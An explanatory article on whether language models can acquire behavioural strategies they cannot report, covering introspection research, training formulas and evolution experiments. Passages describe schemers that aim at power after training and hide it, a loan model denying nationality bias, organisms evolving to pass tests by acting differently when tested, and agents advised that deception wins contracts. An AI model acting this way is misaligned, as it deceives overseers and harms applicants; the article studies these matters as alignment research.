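# Whether language models can have behavioural strategies they cannot verbally report

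## What it means for a model to have a strategy it cannot report

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, and users can ask them about their own behaviour, such as how they reached an answer or whether they treat some people differently from others. A model's self-report is what it says about its own behaviour, reasons or internal state. Training can change how a model behaves without teaching it to describe that behaviour. Researchers therefore ask whether a model can acquire a consistent way of behaving that it cannot put into words, and what evidence would show this.

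### How training changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same across conversations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and they differ with every text. Roughly, the weights hold a model's lasting dispositions, while the activations reflect what it is processing at the moment.

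Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then shape it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Evolutionary methods generate variations and select among them. They can be applied to prompts, the written instructions that precede a user's question, which a person can read and which leave the weights unchanged. They can also be applied to the weights, as in evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights, score each noisy copy, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. Reinforcement learning and evolution are both fitness-based training, which keeps or strengthens whatever gets good results.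 The person who writes fine-tuning examples has at least seen the behaviour being trained, whereas a score does not describe the behaviour that earned it.

Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text before the final answer. Like any other output, it can leave things out.

### The pattern, the trigger and the reason for selection

A behavioural strategy is a pattern of behaviour across situations that helps bring about some result. The term is defined only by behaviour, so a model can have a strategy without having a plan or a goal, or representing the result.

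Take an imaginary bank that uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications. The bank trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each approved loan that the borrower repays. In the training records Norwegian borrowers happened to repay slightly more often. After training, the model approves 80% of Norwegian applicants and 60% of other applicants with the same income, debts and credit history. Nobody wrote this rule or wanted it. An auditor can establish it without asking the model anything, by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications and counting the approvals. (Researchers have run a real loan experiment too, for which see "Behaviours learned for reward that models leave unsaid".)

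If the auditor does ask, the model could describe the pattern, which is that it turns down some applicants whose finances match those of people it approves. It could also describe the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the pattern, which here is nationality. Or it could describe the reason for selection, which is that training kept the pattern because it earned reward.

A model may be able to report one of these but not the others. It might say that it rejects some solvent applicants but blame their debts, which gets the pattern right and the trigger wrong. It might name nationality but say nothing about how the preference arose. The reason for selection is a fact about the training run. The scoring took place outside the network, and the weights may not retain any trace of it beyond the behaviour. A model that answers "probably because lenders like to get their money back" is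 making a guess that anyone could make. Failure to report the reason for selection is therefore weak evidence of anything remarkable, though the bank should worry if the model doesn't report the trigger.

### Three ways a report can fail

Suppose the auditor asks the model what drives its decisions, and it lists income, debts and credit history but leaves out nationality. That answer could have quite different causes.

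The information may not exist in the model in any form that a report could use. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that this is true of rates across situations. Whatever decides a single application has to pass through the activations while the network processes it. But the 20-point gap between nationalities is a property of how the model would treat thousands of applications. On their account, it exists only as the policy in the weights, and no single run of the network represents it. Similarly, a loaded die lands on six more often without containing any record of the odds. The direct test they propose is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations, in this case the model's own rates. If probes fail at every depth of the network, the information is probably absent, or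 at least not there in any simple form.

Alternatively, the information is in the activations but does not reach the model's words. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models with public weights and asked each whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance, but a probe on the same activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where guessing gives 50%. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes then classified all 200 test trials correctly, on alterations absent from its training. One model without this fine-tuning always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with markedly less confidence after a real alteration, so some of the information affected its confidence without changing its answer.

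In the loan model, the equivalent would be a probe that detects, from the activations behind one rejection, that nationality lowered the applicant's chances, while the model's explanation cites debts. But a probe will find nationality in the activations whether or not it affected the decision, because it is on the application form. The auditor needs evidence that this signal affected the decision, for instance from erasing it and checking whether the rejection becomes an approval.

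How the auditor asks the question also matters. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the words. Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It produced the right word in all 20 samples when told that the word begins with u, and in none when given a wrong letter. When the experimenters rejected its answer and let it say that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word. Across the English items that a model had failed 21 times, the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over a plain retry. Xia and colleagues cannot rule out that the letter merely narrowed a search, but either way a model's failure to volunteer something is poor evidence that it cannot produce it. An auditor could hint to the loan model that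 some personal detail plays a role. The auditor would also have to suggest details that play no role, as the experimenters did with wrong letters, because the model's agreement is uninformative if it agrees to every suggestion.

Finally, the model may be able to give the right answer but give a different one. This can happen without any scheming, because training that penalises admissions of discrimination could make "I never consider nationality" the most probable reply regardless of how the model decides. The sign is that the model's answer changes with the form of the question while its behaviour stays the same. On PropensityBench, a test of harmful conduct by AI agents, Blandfort and Pawar got constant denials when they asked about a named model, but graded estimates when they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The loan model might likewise deny any preference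 but pick the Norwegian when the auditor asks which of two matching applicants it would approve. However, the denials on PropensityBench seem to have suppressed general knowledge about AI assistants, so getting round them revealed little about the particular model.

Before saying that a model *cannot* report a strategy, an auditor has to rule out that the model is withholding it. Conversation alone can't rule this out because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, confabulation, a sincere but second-hand self-description and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript. A probe alone isn't enough either. In Ferrara's models the signal was still there at the last layer before the answer, but we would expect the same in a model that was hiding something. Better evidence would come from changing what the model gains or loses by disclosure. If training in candour on unrelated subjects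 leads the model to report its preference for Norwegians, it could have reported it all along. If only training on this particular kind of report does so, the more likely explanation is that the model lacked a path from activations to words.

### Traits, current states and reasons

Self-reports also differ in what they describe, and each kind needs its own check. "I favour Norwegian applicants" reports a trait, a tendency across many cases, and the auditor checks it by counting decisions. "I am leaning towards rejection" reports a current state, and the auditor checks it by reading or altering the model's activations at that moment. "I rejected her because of her debts" makes a causal claim about one answer, and the auditor tests it by changing the applicant's debts and nationality one at a time. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer.

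A model can do well on one kind of self-report and badly on another. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own next response. The models became much better at this, but their descriptions of their general tendencies hardly improved.

People also have difficulty reporting the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, in which 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had any effect. They knew where the stockings lay and which pair they had chosen, but didn't recognise that position had influenced their choice. Similarly, the loan model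 has both the nationality and the decision in plain text, but may still say nothing true about how one affects the other.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from a theory of what plausibly causes what, so their reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. Students who had read the passages reported that these increased the emotional impact, and students who had not read them predicted that they would, to almost the same degree. The passages made no detectable difference, so the students who had read them were no more accurate than those who had only imagined doing so. A language model's training data includes a great deal about lending, in which debts are a standard ground for rejection and nationality is a disreputable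 one. The model could produce its stated reasons from that material without drawing on its own decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged two limits to their evidence about humans. The shoppers may have known that position affected their choice and denied it to avoid looking foolish, and the studies do not show that people could never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, not introspection of the deciding itself. This may defend human introspection, but it is little help to the bank, which wants to know the cause. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct challenge. Its five studies compared people's accounts of how they had chosen between options with computational models of the choices. The accounts were often highly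 accurate, though accuracy varied substantially between people.

### What counts as introspection

A self-report can be correct without being based on access to internal states, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which correct reports count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied the definition to two cases.

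In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan grant that a charitable reader could match some of the steps to events inside the network, but they think it far more likely that the model was imitating the way human writers talk. The account doesn't meet their definition because it lacks a causal link to the process it describes.

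The other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next token. The user sets it, and the model has no direct access to it. When asked simply to estimate its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually replied that it had none. Comșa and Shanahan then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered HIGH. The model had inferred the temperature from its effect on the sentence's style. Its answers were not always right, but Comșa and Shanahan count the successes as a minimal case of introspection.

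*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is far too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his bodily state caused it, but he has not introspected. He learned of the fever without privileged access, which is a way of knowing about oneself that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour. For Song and colleagues, a model introspects only if it obtains information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

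They also reran the temperature case on four newer models. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, whatever the temperature setting. When the models judged whether a sentence was generated at a high or a low temperature, they were no more accurate than chance, and they did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. This counts against the temperature case even on the lightweight definition, because that definition requires accuracy. However, the original Gemini models were no longer available for a direct comparison.

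The stricter definition is also odd, because it makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do efficiently. A model might lose the ability when somebody builds an efficient probe, even though nothing in the model has changed. However, Song and colleagues restrict the comparison to third parties "without special knowledge of the situation", and a ready-made probe may count as special knowledge.

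Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises another objection to the temperature case. A person could infer from a disordered paragraph she wrote that its author was anxious, but she could do the same with a stranger's paragraph. The model also works from public text, so the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" remains open. Nobody can sensibly ask this about a hunger they feel. Zakharova also argues that current models lack the persisting subject that introspection requires. That objection matters less for the loan model, because the bank needs true statements about the model's conduct whether or not there is a subject behind them.

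Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out criteria that experiments can come closer to applying. A model's description of its state must be accurate and causally depend on that state. The influence must run inside the network and not through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature case. Lastly, the model must represent that it is in the state before it says so. If an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the reply "I am thinking about love" may just be the stimulated word inserted into a stock phrase. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

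The choice of definition matters in practice to the bank. Given a log of its last thousand decisions, the loan model may well infer that it favours Norwegians. This could count as introspection on the lightweight view, since the strategy led to the decisions and the decisions led to the report. It would not count on the stricter view, because the auditor or any other model could read the same log. The report is true and useful either way. But a strategy that operates only in rare circumstances may have left no trace in the log, and the model could then report it without outside evidence only if it had privileged access. Whether models have such access has to be tested by experiment (see "Whether models predict themselves better than outsiders can").

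## Why selection on results need not yield a describable strategy

The loan model is rewarded for repaid loans, and its training includes no questions about how it decides. Training therefore does not directly shape what the model says about itself, and any change in its self-reports is a side effect of changes that improved its decisions.

Side effects can be large, though. The decisions and the answers come from the same weights, so an adjustment that makes the model favour Norwegians might also make it more likely to say so. Much of the disagreement about unreportable strategies is over how large this side effect is likely to be. The formulas developers use in training show where it arises.

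### Two training formulas

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some form of policy gradient. The basic update is:

θ_new = θ + α · R · ∇log p(y | x)

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is the output the model produced, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. R is the reward, and the learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇log p(y | x), has one number for each weight, the rate at which log p(y | x) rises as that weight increases. A positive reward therefore makes y more probable. In practice, the software first subtracts an average reward from R, so outputs with below-average rewards become less probable.

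"What drives your decisions?" never appears as x, so the update contains no term for any answer to it. The probability of an answer can still change, because it depends on the same θ. Call the question q and a possible answer r. For a small step, calculus gives:

change in log p(r | q) ≈ α · R · [∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(r | q)]

The bracket is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two gradients. It is zero if the two outputs depend on separate weights, positive if the adjustments that favour the loan decision also favour the answer, and negative if they work against it. Its value does not depend on whether r is true.

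Evolution strategies dispense with the gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. The standard update is:

θ_new = θ + (α / nσ) · Σ R_i ε_i

The software makes n noisy copies of the model. For copy i, it draws ε_i, a list of random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies these by σ, which sets the strength of the noise, and adds them to the model's weights, θ. R_i is the reward copy i earns, and Σ sums over all copies. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per round. They also rescaled each round's rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and folded 1/σ into the learning rate.

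The policy gradient does not change a weight that affects only self-reports, because the weight's gradient is zero for every loan decision. Evolution strategies add noise to that weight along with all the others, then move it towards the noise in any copy of the model that decides loans well.

### A model with two weights

Imagine a model with just two weights. The weight *a* sets how strongly it favours Norwegian applicants, and *b* sets how strongly it says it favours them. The reward equals *a*. Both weights start at 0, so the model has no preference and reports none. Take σ = 1 and four copies whose noise covers every combination of up and down:

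| Noise in *a* | Noise in *b* | Reward | Reward × noise in *a* | Reward × noise in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Sum** | | | **+4** | **0** |

Since n is 4 and σ is 1, the software multiplies the sums by α/4. This raises *a* by α but leaves *b* unchanged, because a copy with a high *b* and a copy with a low *b* both earned good rewards, and their contributions to the sum cancel. If training continues this way until the model favours Norwegians by 20 percentage points, it will still report that it treats everyone alike.

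Real noise does not cancel exactly. With 30 random copies and rescaled rewards, *b* would typically move up or down by about 0.18α per round (α divided by the square root of 30). Over 100 rounds, *a* would rise by about 100α, while *b* would typically end up about 1.8α from where it began. Such drift can change what a model says about itself without making the report more accurate.

Now let the report depend on *b* + *k*·*a*, where *k* is a fixed number. The update still raises *a* by α and leaves *b* the same, but the report now moves by *k*·α. With *k* = 1, a model that favours Norwegians by 20 points reports 20 points. With *k* = 0.1 it reports 2, and with a negative *k* it reports disfavouring them. In a real model, *k* stands for the overlap between the two gradients in the bracket above, which may differ for every pair of behaviour and question. The argument from unscored answers shows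 only that nothing in training pushes *k* towards 1, so experiments are needed to find out how much behaviour and report share inside a language model.

Developers do score some of a model's answers about itself, but not necessarily for how accurately they describe its behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding the company's language model, Beam, for keeping to the identity of a helpful AI assistant trained by Reflection. Such training pushes *b* towards an answer the developer chose in advance.

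If the reward has no fixed standard, a model's self-descriptions can vary widely. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, mostly on questions about itself and had it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Before training, the model always gave its name and maker correctly. The 60 training runs produced different results, and the trained models claimed identities ranging from Llama-3, another company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings, though some of the trained models said yes to almost any question. This toy project rewarded the self-descriptions directly, so it doesn't show what happens when training leaves them out.

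### The breeder's equation

Breeders of plants and animals have long had to predict what selection does to a trait. Their basic formula is:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation that parents pass on in a simple additive way. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a field of maize averages 200 cm, the chosen parents average 220 cm, and heritability is 0.4, then the next generation should average 208 cm.

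Selection of models is close enough to breeding for the formula to be useful. In population genetics the correspondence can even be exact: Stillwell (2026), in *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, notes that in a standard simple case, selection changes gene frequencies by half a step of natural-gradient ascent on mean fitness. (A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes a probability distribution.)

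Suppose the bank makes 100 variants of its model and keeps the 20 whose loans perform best. It also tests how accurately each variant describes its own decisions, but ignores the results when choosing. If the 100 variants average 50% accuracy and so do the 20 survivors, the selection differential is zero, and accuracy will not improve however heritable it is. If the survivors happen to average 55% and heritability is 0.6, the next generation should average 53%. Heritability can be low even when the weights pass on unchanged, because a variant may have scored well on a short test by luck. ("Experiments that evolve prompts, proposals and weights" gives measured values.)

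Selecting for one trait can also change other traits that share its causes. Breeders who selected dairy cows for milk yield, for example, also got less fertile cows. This correlated response equals the change in the selected trait multiplied by a slope. The slope is the genetic covariance of the two traits divided by the genetic variance of the selected one, and in the two-weight model it is *k*. It can be negative, as it was for milk yield and fertility. If the loan variants that decide best also tend to give the most polished and conventional explanations, selection for good decisions would make their reports worse.

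Reflection AI borrowed a related equation to forecast how Beam's behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. Let f be the share of outputs that show some behaviour, and L its log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)). Then:

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · f(1 − f)

The left side is the rate at which L changes during training. The constant c describes the training recipe, and g is the behaviour's advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. A behaviour with zero advantage is "frozen" at its previous frequency. We would expect this of a self-report that nobody scores.

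The company fitted c on one run. A companion equation for reward then predicted the gains on separate parts of the reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The behaviour equation also predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a given misbehaviour. None of these predictions was about self-reports.

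The factor f(1 − f) is close to zero when a behaviour is very rare, so even a large reward has little effect at first. Beam seldom declined to answer questions beyond its knowledge, so Reflection AI had to teach it to decline by example before reward could strengthen the habit. Similarly, a bank could not reward the loan model for admitting that it favours Norwegians if the model never made such an admission.

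Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, it also began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation, and its developers added penalties to stop this. Training on one kind of task can therefore change outputs on another, but Beam was still asking questions, and describing a habit is a different act from having it.

### Different motives behind the same rewards

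Very different internal processes can earn the same rewards but would give the model different things to report. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat a model as a mixture of cognitive patterns, meaning internal computations that influence its actions in some contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern when the actions it favours earn reward. They draw a causal graph from a pattern's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment, and expect to find patterns whose actions cause their own selection.

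On a simple version of the graph, three kinds of pattern can do this as well as possible:

- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. In the loan model it would approve a Norwegian because it predicts that the approval will score well.
- A schemer aims at something that being selected makes possible, such as power after training. It would approve the same applicant because a good score brings it closer to that.
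- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, each of which happens to go with reward in some setting. It might contain a push towards approving Norwegians and another towards rejecting people with large debts, and nothing about scores at all.

The bank would see the same decisions from all of them. But the fitness-seeker and the schemer choose by predicting reward or selection, so their computation has to represent whichever one they predict. They could in principle report it, though the schemer would have a reason not to. The kludge has no such representation to report, so at best it could name nationality.

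This is an inference from Mallen and Shlegeris's model, not part of it. They use "motivation" only to predict outputs from inputs, and don't claim that the network contains mechanisms shaped like motivations or beliefs. Still, if a network kept finding the highest reward without further training after the bank changed what it rewards, that would be hard to explain without some internal estimate of reward.

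It therefore matters how common kludges are. Current models stay fairly close to their pretrained behaviour even after reinforcement learning, and many never find tricks that would have earned them more reward. If a developer uses only a few reward functions, one narrow drive for each may be enough. But narrow drives fail in unfamiliar training tasks, where a general pattern such as reward-seeking still works. In the toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026), reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough.

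The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI taught successive versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers another, and later versions more often chose what the grader favoured. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes to settle such disputes by measuring the training pressures on each trait, where people have mostly relied on qualitative arguments.

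### Strategies that match no internal variable

The weights may not contain even the narrow drive "favour Norwegians". The 20-point gap could be the sum of many slight effects, from surnames, postcodes, previous banks and turns of phrase, none of which amounts to a preference about nationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program whose critic complained that it thought it should get its queen out early. The program did tend to do this, but the tendency came from the interaction of its parts, none of which was a rule about the queen. If a model makes its reports by reading some internal variable, it would have no variable to read for a strategy of this kind.

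The argument depends on a case where the effects of surname, postcode and bank combine only in the decision itself. A strategy spread over many neurons is not enough, because a linear probe of the sort Blandfort and Pawar propose can combine thousands of activations into one number. If the effects all feed into one such sum, the model does have a variable for the preference. Even without such a variable, the model could report its strategy by imagining pairs of matching applicants and working out what it would decide about each, but this requires a separate ability to predict its own decisions well.

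Some evidence also suggests that training changes models in simpler ways than this argument implies. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) analysed how reinforcement learning changes a model's weight matrices. They kept only the largest rank-1 part of the change to each matrix, which responds to a single direction in the matrix's input and writes a single direction to its output. These parts alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of unrelated adjustments. But a language model has many such matrices, and a direction that improves reasoning need not correspond to anything that has a name.

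Evolution in software provides clear cases of strategies that nothing inside the agent describes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers, including one by Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms. These are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, and they copy themselves faster if they also perform certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop the beneficial ones. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

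Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, half of its kind would go on to copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and, as the organisms ran, deleting any that copied faster than their ancestors.

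These organisms can naturally be described as playing dead, which is a behavioural strategy in the full sense. Yet no organism had a concept of a test or of Ofria. Each contained only instructions that halted copying on certain inputs, and those instructions were useful because of the history of deletions. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a learning process in which the population gains information about its environment. On that view, learning took place without any individual organism doing it.

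Another case in the collection resembles the loan model more closely. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the networks had evolved simply to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. If one of these networks had been able to talk and had explained itself from what it knew of the task, it would have said that it had learned to recognise poison, which is the kind of plausible but false account that Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

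These cases offer only limited evidence about language models, however, because digital organisms and tiny networks cannot represent a test or a poison in words, no matter how they are trained. A language model has already learned about tests, borrowers and discrimination from text before it receives any reward, and it may use that knowledge.

### The case for shared representations

To predict human writing, a network has to learn both what people do and how people describe it. A novel may call a character reckless and then show him betting his house on a horse, or show the bet first and then have another character call him reckless. A single representation of recklessness, used for both acting and describing, takes less capacity than two separate ones. Pretraining would therefore leave the model with many behavioural tendencies that are already tied to their names.

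Suppose a developer then rewards such a model for risky choices. The representation of recklessness already influences many outputs, so a small increase in its strength changes behaviour a lot, and the gradient there is steep. A new, nameless mechanism would have to grow from almost nothing. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this sort, and the factor f(1 − f) in Beam's equation likewise favours behaviours that are already fairly common over rare ones. When somebody later asks the model about its attitude to risk, its answer draws on the representation that training has just strengthened. This happens without anyone rewarding the answer, because *k* was large from the beginning.

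A broader version of this theory holds that pretraining teaches a model many personas and later training selects among them. Engels and Nanda (2026) discuss this idea as the persona selection model in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* If reward shifts the model towards a bolder character, the model should also adopt the way that character talks about itself. The resulting reports will not always be honest, because human writing contains many loan officers who discriminate and deny it, and a model that had taken on such a character would deny it too.

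There is evidence that traits change together. OpenAI rewarded a model for truthfulness, openness to correction and similar traits, and found broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, including gains in subject areas left out of training. They got much weaker results on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. All these results concern behaviour, so they make shared representations more likely but don't show that models' descriptions of their behaviour change too.

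The findings of Engels and Nanda are harder to interpret. They studied models that learn by imitating a teacher model's outputs, and found that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. For confusion about the date, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples made no difference, but replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the confusion. Training can evidently pass on a trait through text that does not visibly show it. Persona selection would explain this, and so would subliminal learning, in which traits pass between models with the same starting weights through unrelated data. Subliminal learning does not require a concept with a name. Engels and Nanda list seven hypotheses and do not settle on one.

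The theory is strongest for traits that people often talk about, such as recklessness, and much weaker for a rule like "approve applications whose reference number ends in 7", for which pretraining supplies no ready-made concept. To report its strategy, the model also has to apply the concept to itself. It could represent favouritism towards Norwegians well and still give the standard answer that it treats everyone fairly, because earlier training firmly fixed that answer.

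### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly over training that changes behaviour while leaving out all descriptions of it:

| Test | If behaviour and report share little | If they share a named concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before and after training | Reports stay the same, apart from random drift | Reports shift along with behaviour |
| Train for longer | The gap between conduct and report widens | Reports keep pace with conduct |
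| Compare familiar traits with arbitrary rules | Both go unreported | The model reports familiar traits better |
| Suppress the internal direction that carries the behaviour | Behaviour changes and the report does not | Both change |

A model that describes itself as reckless after training may be guessing from what it knows of such training, so an experimenter comparing familiar traits with arbitrary rules should also train a cautious model in the same way and check that the descriptions differ. Suppressing the direction is a more direct test, but researchers have to find it first. In some cases, they have found a single vector that accounts for a trained tendency (see "Behaviours taught by example that models can name").

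Neither theory implies that only reinforcement learning can produce strategies a model cannot report. Supervised fine-tuning uses the policy-gradient formula with R set to 1 and the developer's example in place of y. If the examples contain only loan decisions, this training does not score self-reports either. So if a model learns a tendency from such examples and can describe it without guessing, that ability must be a side effect of the training, and *k* for that tendency is greater than zero.

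## Experiments that evolve prompts, proposals and weights

Researchers have run experiments that evolve a language model's prompts, its proposals or its weights. A bank evolving its loan model, for example, could leave the weights fixed and vary the written instructions that precede each application, keeping the versions that made money. It could also select the model's best proposals and show them to the model to improve on, or it could vary the weights. These methods differ in what the model can use to report on itself, because it can read its instructions and earlier proposals but not its weights. Researchers have seldom asked the evolved models to describe what they do.

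### Strategies written in the prompt

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected among prompts. Their market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One version of the market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged one unit for each token they wrote.

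Agents that ran out of money left the market. To replace each one, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation. In a neutral version no money changed hands, and the software removed two random agents per round and copied random survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, with these average results:

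| Market | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Under the fines, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, so the typical early agent was heading for bankruptcy. The collapse in the other market is more surprising, because payment there did not depend on accuracy. But Claude is much better at such problems when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. Breeders see the same kind of correlated response when selecting cows for milk yield lowers their fertility. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values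 in Machine Intelligence*, found a similar side effect in a simulation without a language model, where harmful traits spread because they happened to score well on a test.

In the neutral market, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. The rise is not statistically significant over ten runs, but Claude may tend to add instructions about care and checking when rewriting. That tendency could also explain some of the improvement under fines, although accuracy ended significantly higher there than in the neutral market. The fall to 10% is more reliable evidence of selection, because it went against any such tendency.

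Pilgrim and colleagues did not ask the agents about themselves. The agents would hardly have needed introspection to say how they go about answering. Late prompts in the token market contain phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", so an agent could describe its habit by repeating its instructions. It could not know why the habit had spread, because nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market paid, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory. But an agent could describe its behaviour without knowing why that behaviour had been selected.

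Such an agent would find it harder to say how often it is right. It would not learn from instructions to stay silent that nine answers in ten are wrong. It would have to infer this from what it knows about language models and long multiplication, and it might infer poorly.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did question its agents, which were language models bidding for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs and abilities, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between two bidders based on what they told it. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet the terms. After a session, an agent read the record, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. Some agents reflected freely,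 some received advice to stay honest, and others received advice that truthfulness is a disadvantage and "Ethics are secondary to victory".

Each agent revised its instructions only once, with no competing variants and no inheritance over generations, so what Ying and colleagues call self-evolution is one step of verbal reflection.

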